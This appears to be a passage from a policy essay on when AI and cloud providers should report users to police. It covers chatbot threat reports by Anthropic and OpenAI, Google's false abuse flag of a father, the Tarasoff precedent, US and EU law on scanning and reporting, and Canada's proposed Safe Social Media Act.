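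The Florida report is weak evidence on whether a lower threshold is wise, though it is sometimes presented as the opposite choice to Tumbler Ridge, for instance in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). In the messages, which *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes from the arrest report, the woman named a target, mentioned a weapon and said she would do it "right" now. Those messages would probably have met OpenAI's old threshold as well. The case also shows how little time a provider may have. About 20 hours passed between the two messages, so if she had meant the first one literally, a report after the second would have come too late.

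OpenAI has also reported users. Its software detected a Florida man's threats to kill his former girlfriend, and the company told the FBI, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). The man pleaded guilty in a stalking case in August, according to Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026). A guilty plea is better evidence than an arrest that a report was justified, but it doesn't prove that he would have carried out the threats.

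Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counted at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August. Such a count is biased towards reports that led to arrests, because a visit in which officers talk to a teenager and leave rarely makes the news.

Human reviewers can also wrongly clear someone. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. According to the suit, a safety team reviewed the account the next day, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and logs that named people he was targeting, and then restored his access. The woman says she also warned OpenAI herself. If her account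 is accurate, OpenAI left him with access despite a correct flag and a complaint from the victim.

### The photographs that Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment, so he took some with his phone, which automatically copied them to Google's cloud. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

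Two days after the father took the pictures, Google disabled his account. Its classifier for new abuse images had flagged them, and Google's process called for an employee to look at them before the company reported him. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

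The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the father's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator decided that no crime had occurred, but couldn't reach him to say so because his phone number and email address no longer worked. The father later told Google that the police had cleared him, but it still wouldn't reopen his account. The New York Times reported his case and a similar one involving a father in Texas in August 2022, and Google stood by its decisions in both.

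A second review didn't help here because the reviewer, like the classifier, had the picture of a child's genitals but not the nurse's request. The appeal supplied the missing facts, and medical records could have confirmed them. Such an appeal needs someone with the time to check outside evidence and the authority to reverse the decision.

The police investigation worked better than the appeal, but only after officers had searched much of an innocent man's private life. Google could have used the result to reopen his account and to label the case as a false alarm for its classifier, as a bank does when a cardholder confirms a payment.

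### Where to set the threshold for a police report

People who want more reports to the police can point to the eight deaths in the shooting. Eby said soon afterward that OpenAI had had the opportunity to prevent it. OpenAI defends its new criteria on the more specific ground that people who go on to commit violence may never type out whom they will attack, how and when. The earlier illustration of response thresholds set the threshold for a police report at a 90% chance of guilt, on the assumption that a report would prevent only modest harm. A realistic chance of saving several lives would lower that threshold a lot.

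How much a report prevents depends on what the police can do with it. Writing about violence is often legal, but officers may still be able to visit, talk to the family, check for guns and arrange a mental health assessment. In some places they can also ask a court to remove the guns. A police force that receives hundreds of vague reports a month will follow up properly on few of them.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, takes the opposite side. JCCF (2026) describes AI as a private tool for testing ideas and exploring doubts, and argues that regulation in response to Tumbler Ridge may violate the right against unreasonable search. It also objects to a separate bill on police powers that lowers the standard for access to subscriber information. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan these conversations, so a lower threshold for reports would add little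 machine reading. But it would add more reading by employees and many more contacts with the police, which are what most users would mind.

After the shooting, OpenAI also justified restraint by saying that an unnecessary police visit can distress a person and their family. Police visits can also be fatal. About a fifth of the people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States had signs of mental illness. Sending a clinician first would reduce this danger where such a service exists.

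Fear of being reported could also silence the people a provider most needs to find. The nearest precedent is in psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone has a duty to protect that person. Many states then passed laws about warning potential victims. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that the laws making warnings mandatory raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped talking about violence or therapists avoided patients who did. This is one study, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways. A chatbot also does less to calm someone than months of treatment with a therapist. But the Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests that some people tell a model things they tell nobody else, and they may stop once they read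 about her arrest.

The case for dropping the requirement that violence be imminent seems much stronger than the case for accepting less credible threats. Requiring imminence excludes people whom there is still time to help, whereas requiring credibility screens out novelists, people making angry jokes and people exploring a dark thought, who vastly outnumber attackers. A provider could also lower the threshold for review by a clinician further than the threshold for a police report.

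Many of the Canadian critics care more about who sets the threshold than about where it is set. Owen and Hayes, at McGill University, want online harms law to cover chatbots. CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic, says OpenAI has not done everything it promised and argues for enforceable duties. Bélisle-Pipon objects that the company offered ministers internal changes in place of government oversight. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that other experts urged caution about a new law. Ministers and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. These experts would have no commercial interest in the outcome, but more strangers would read the conversations.

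### What American law requires

US law is strictest about CSAM. A provider that has actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. The statute also shields providers from most lawsuits over their reports. A company in Google's position therefore faces much more legal risk from wrongly failing to report than from wrongly reporting a father.

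Under the same statute, providers don't have to search for CSAM. Congress has a constitutional reason to leave this voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and generally requires a warrant to read someone's private messages. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. But if the government compels the search, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state. Defendants could then argue that the company needed a warrant, and ask the court to exclude the evidence. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1989, when it held that railways testing their crews for drugs under federal rules were acting for the government.

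Two later appeals concern searches made after a company's software flagged a file. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. The court held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent, and that opening the email was a search that went beyond AOL's own. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four attachments that no employee opened at the time. A police officer viewed them without a warrant, and the court held that he had needed one. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result on similar facts a year earlier.

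Neither case made the provider an agent of the state, and courts have generally held that the duty to report doesn't do so by itself. But both give the government's status legal weight, which is why a mandate to scan could backfire by letting guilty people challenge the evidence. They also create a trade-off with privacy, because the police can usually look at a file without a warrant if an employee looked at it before the company reported it. Reports are therefore more useful when more employees read customers' content.

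The duty to report CSAM doesn't extend to threats of violence. Federal law allows the communications providers it covers to disclose messages when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, but it doesn't require them to. The families in the Tumbler Ridge cases therefore have to rely on other grounds, such as negligence.

Those lawsuits could discourage scanning. OpenAI is in court partly because it flagged the account, and a provider that never scanned would have had no warning to ignore. If courts punish providers only for misuse they knew about, some may choose not to scan, as Javadi and colleagues feared in 2020. Courts could avoid this by also considering whether a careful provider would have scanned.

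### What European law forbids and permits

Article 8 of the DSA bars EU governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor the information they store or transmit, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Governments and courts can still issue specific orders. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's highest court allowed a national court to order the removal of a defamatory post and equivalent copies. Governments and courts can therefore order a provider to block one known picture, but not to scan every conversation for scams. Article 8 doesn't stop a company from scanning voluntarily, within the limits of data-protection law.

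Article 18 of the DSA already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen, even if they aren't imminent. It is debatable whether the article covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does, a case like Tumbler Ridge in the EU would have been a question of legal compliance as well as company policy.

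Voluntary scanning for CSAM has had a less stable legal basis. EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages between people, so in 2021 lawmakers passed a temporary exemption that let email and messaging services keep looking for CSAM. They extended it once, but the European Parliament rejected a further extension in March 2026, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April while talks about a permanent law continued. The lapse matters most for messaging apps. A user's conversation with a model isn't a message to another person, so an AI provider that checks uploads probably depends more on the General Data Protection Regulation than on this exemption.

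### Canada's bill

On 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and set separate duties for AI chatbots. A service would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves or others, and direct them to immediate support from a human being, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. This adds a step between refusal and a police report. It requires much weaker evidence than a report because giving a novelist a helpline number by mistake does very little harm.

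Under the bill, the commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content suggesting that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. Guidelines are weaker than a fixed duty to report, but a company that ignored them would find it harder to defend a decision like OpenAI's. The bill wouldn't require services to monitor all harmful content proactively, so it mostly governs what a provider does with a flag it already has.

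In early December the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). Most of the argument in the committee has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech.
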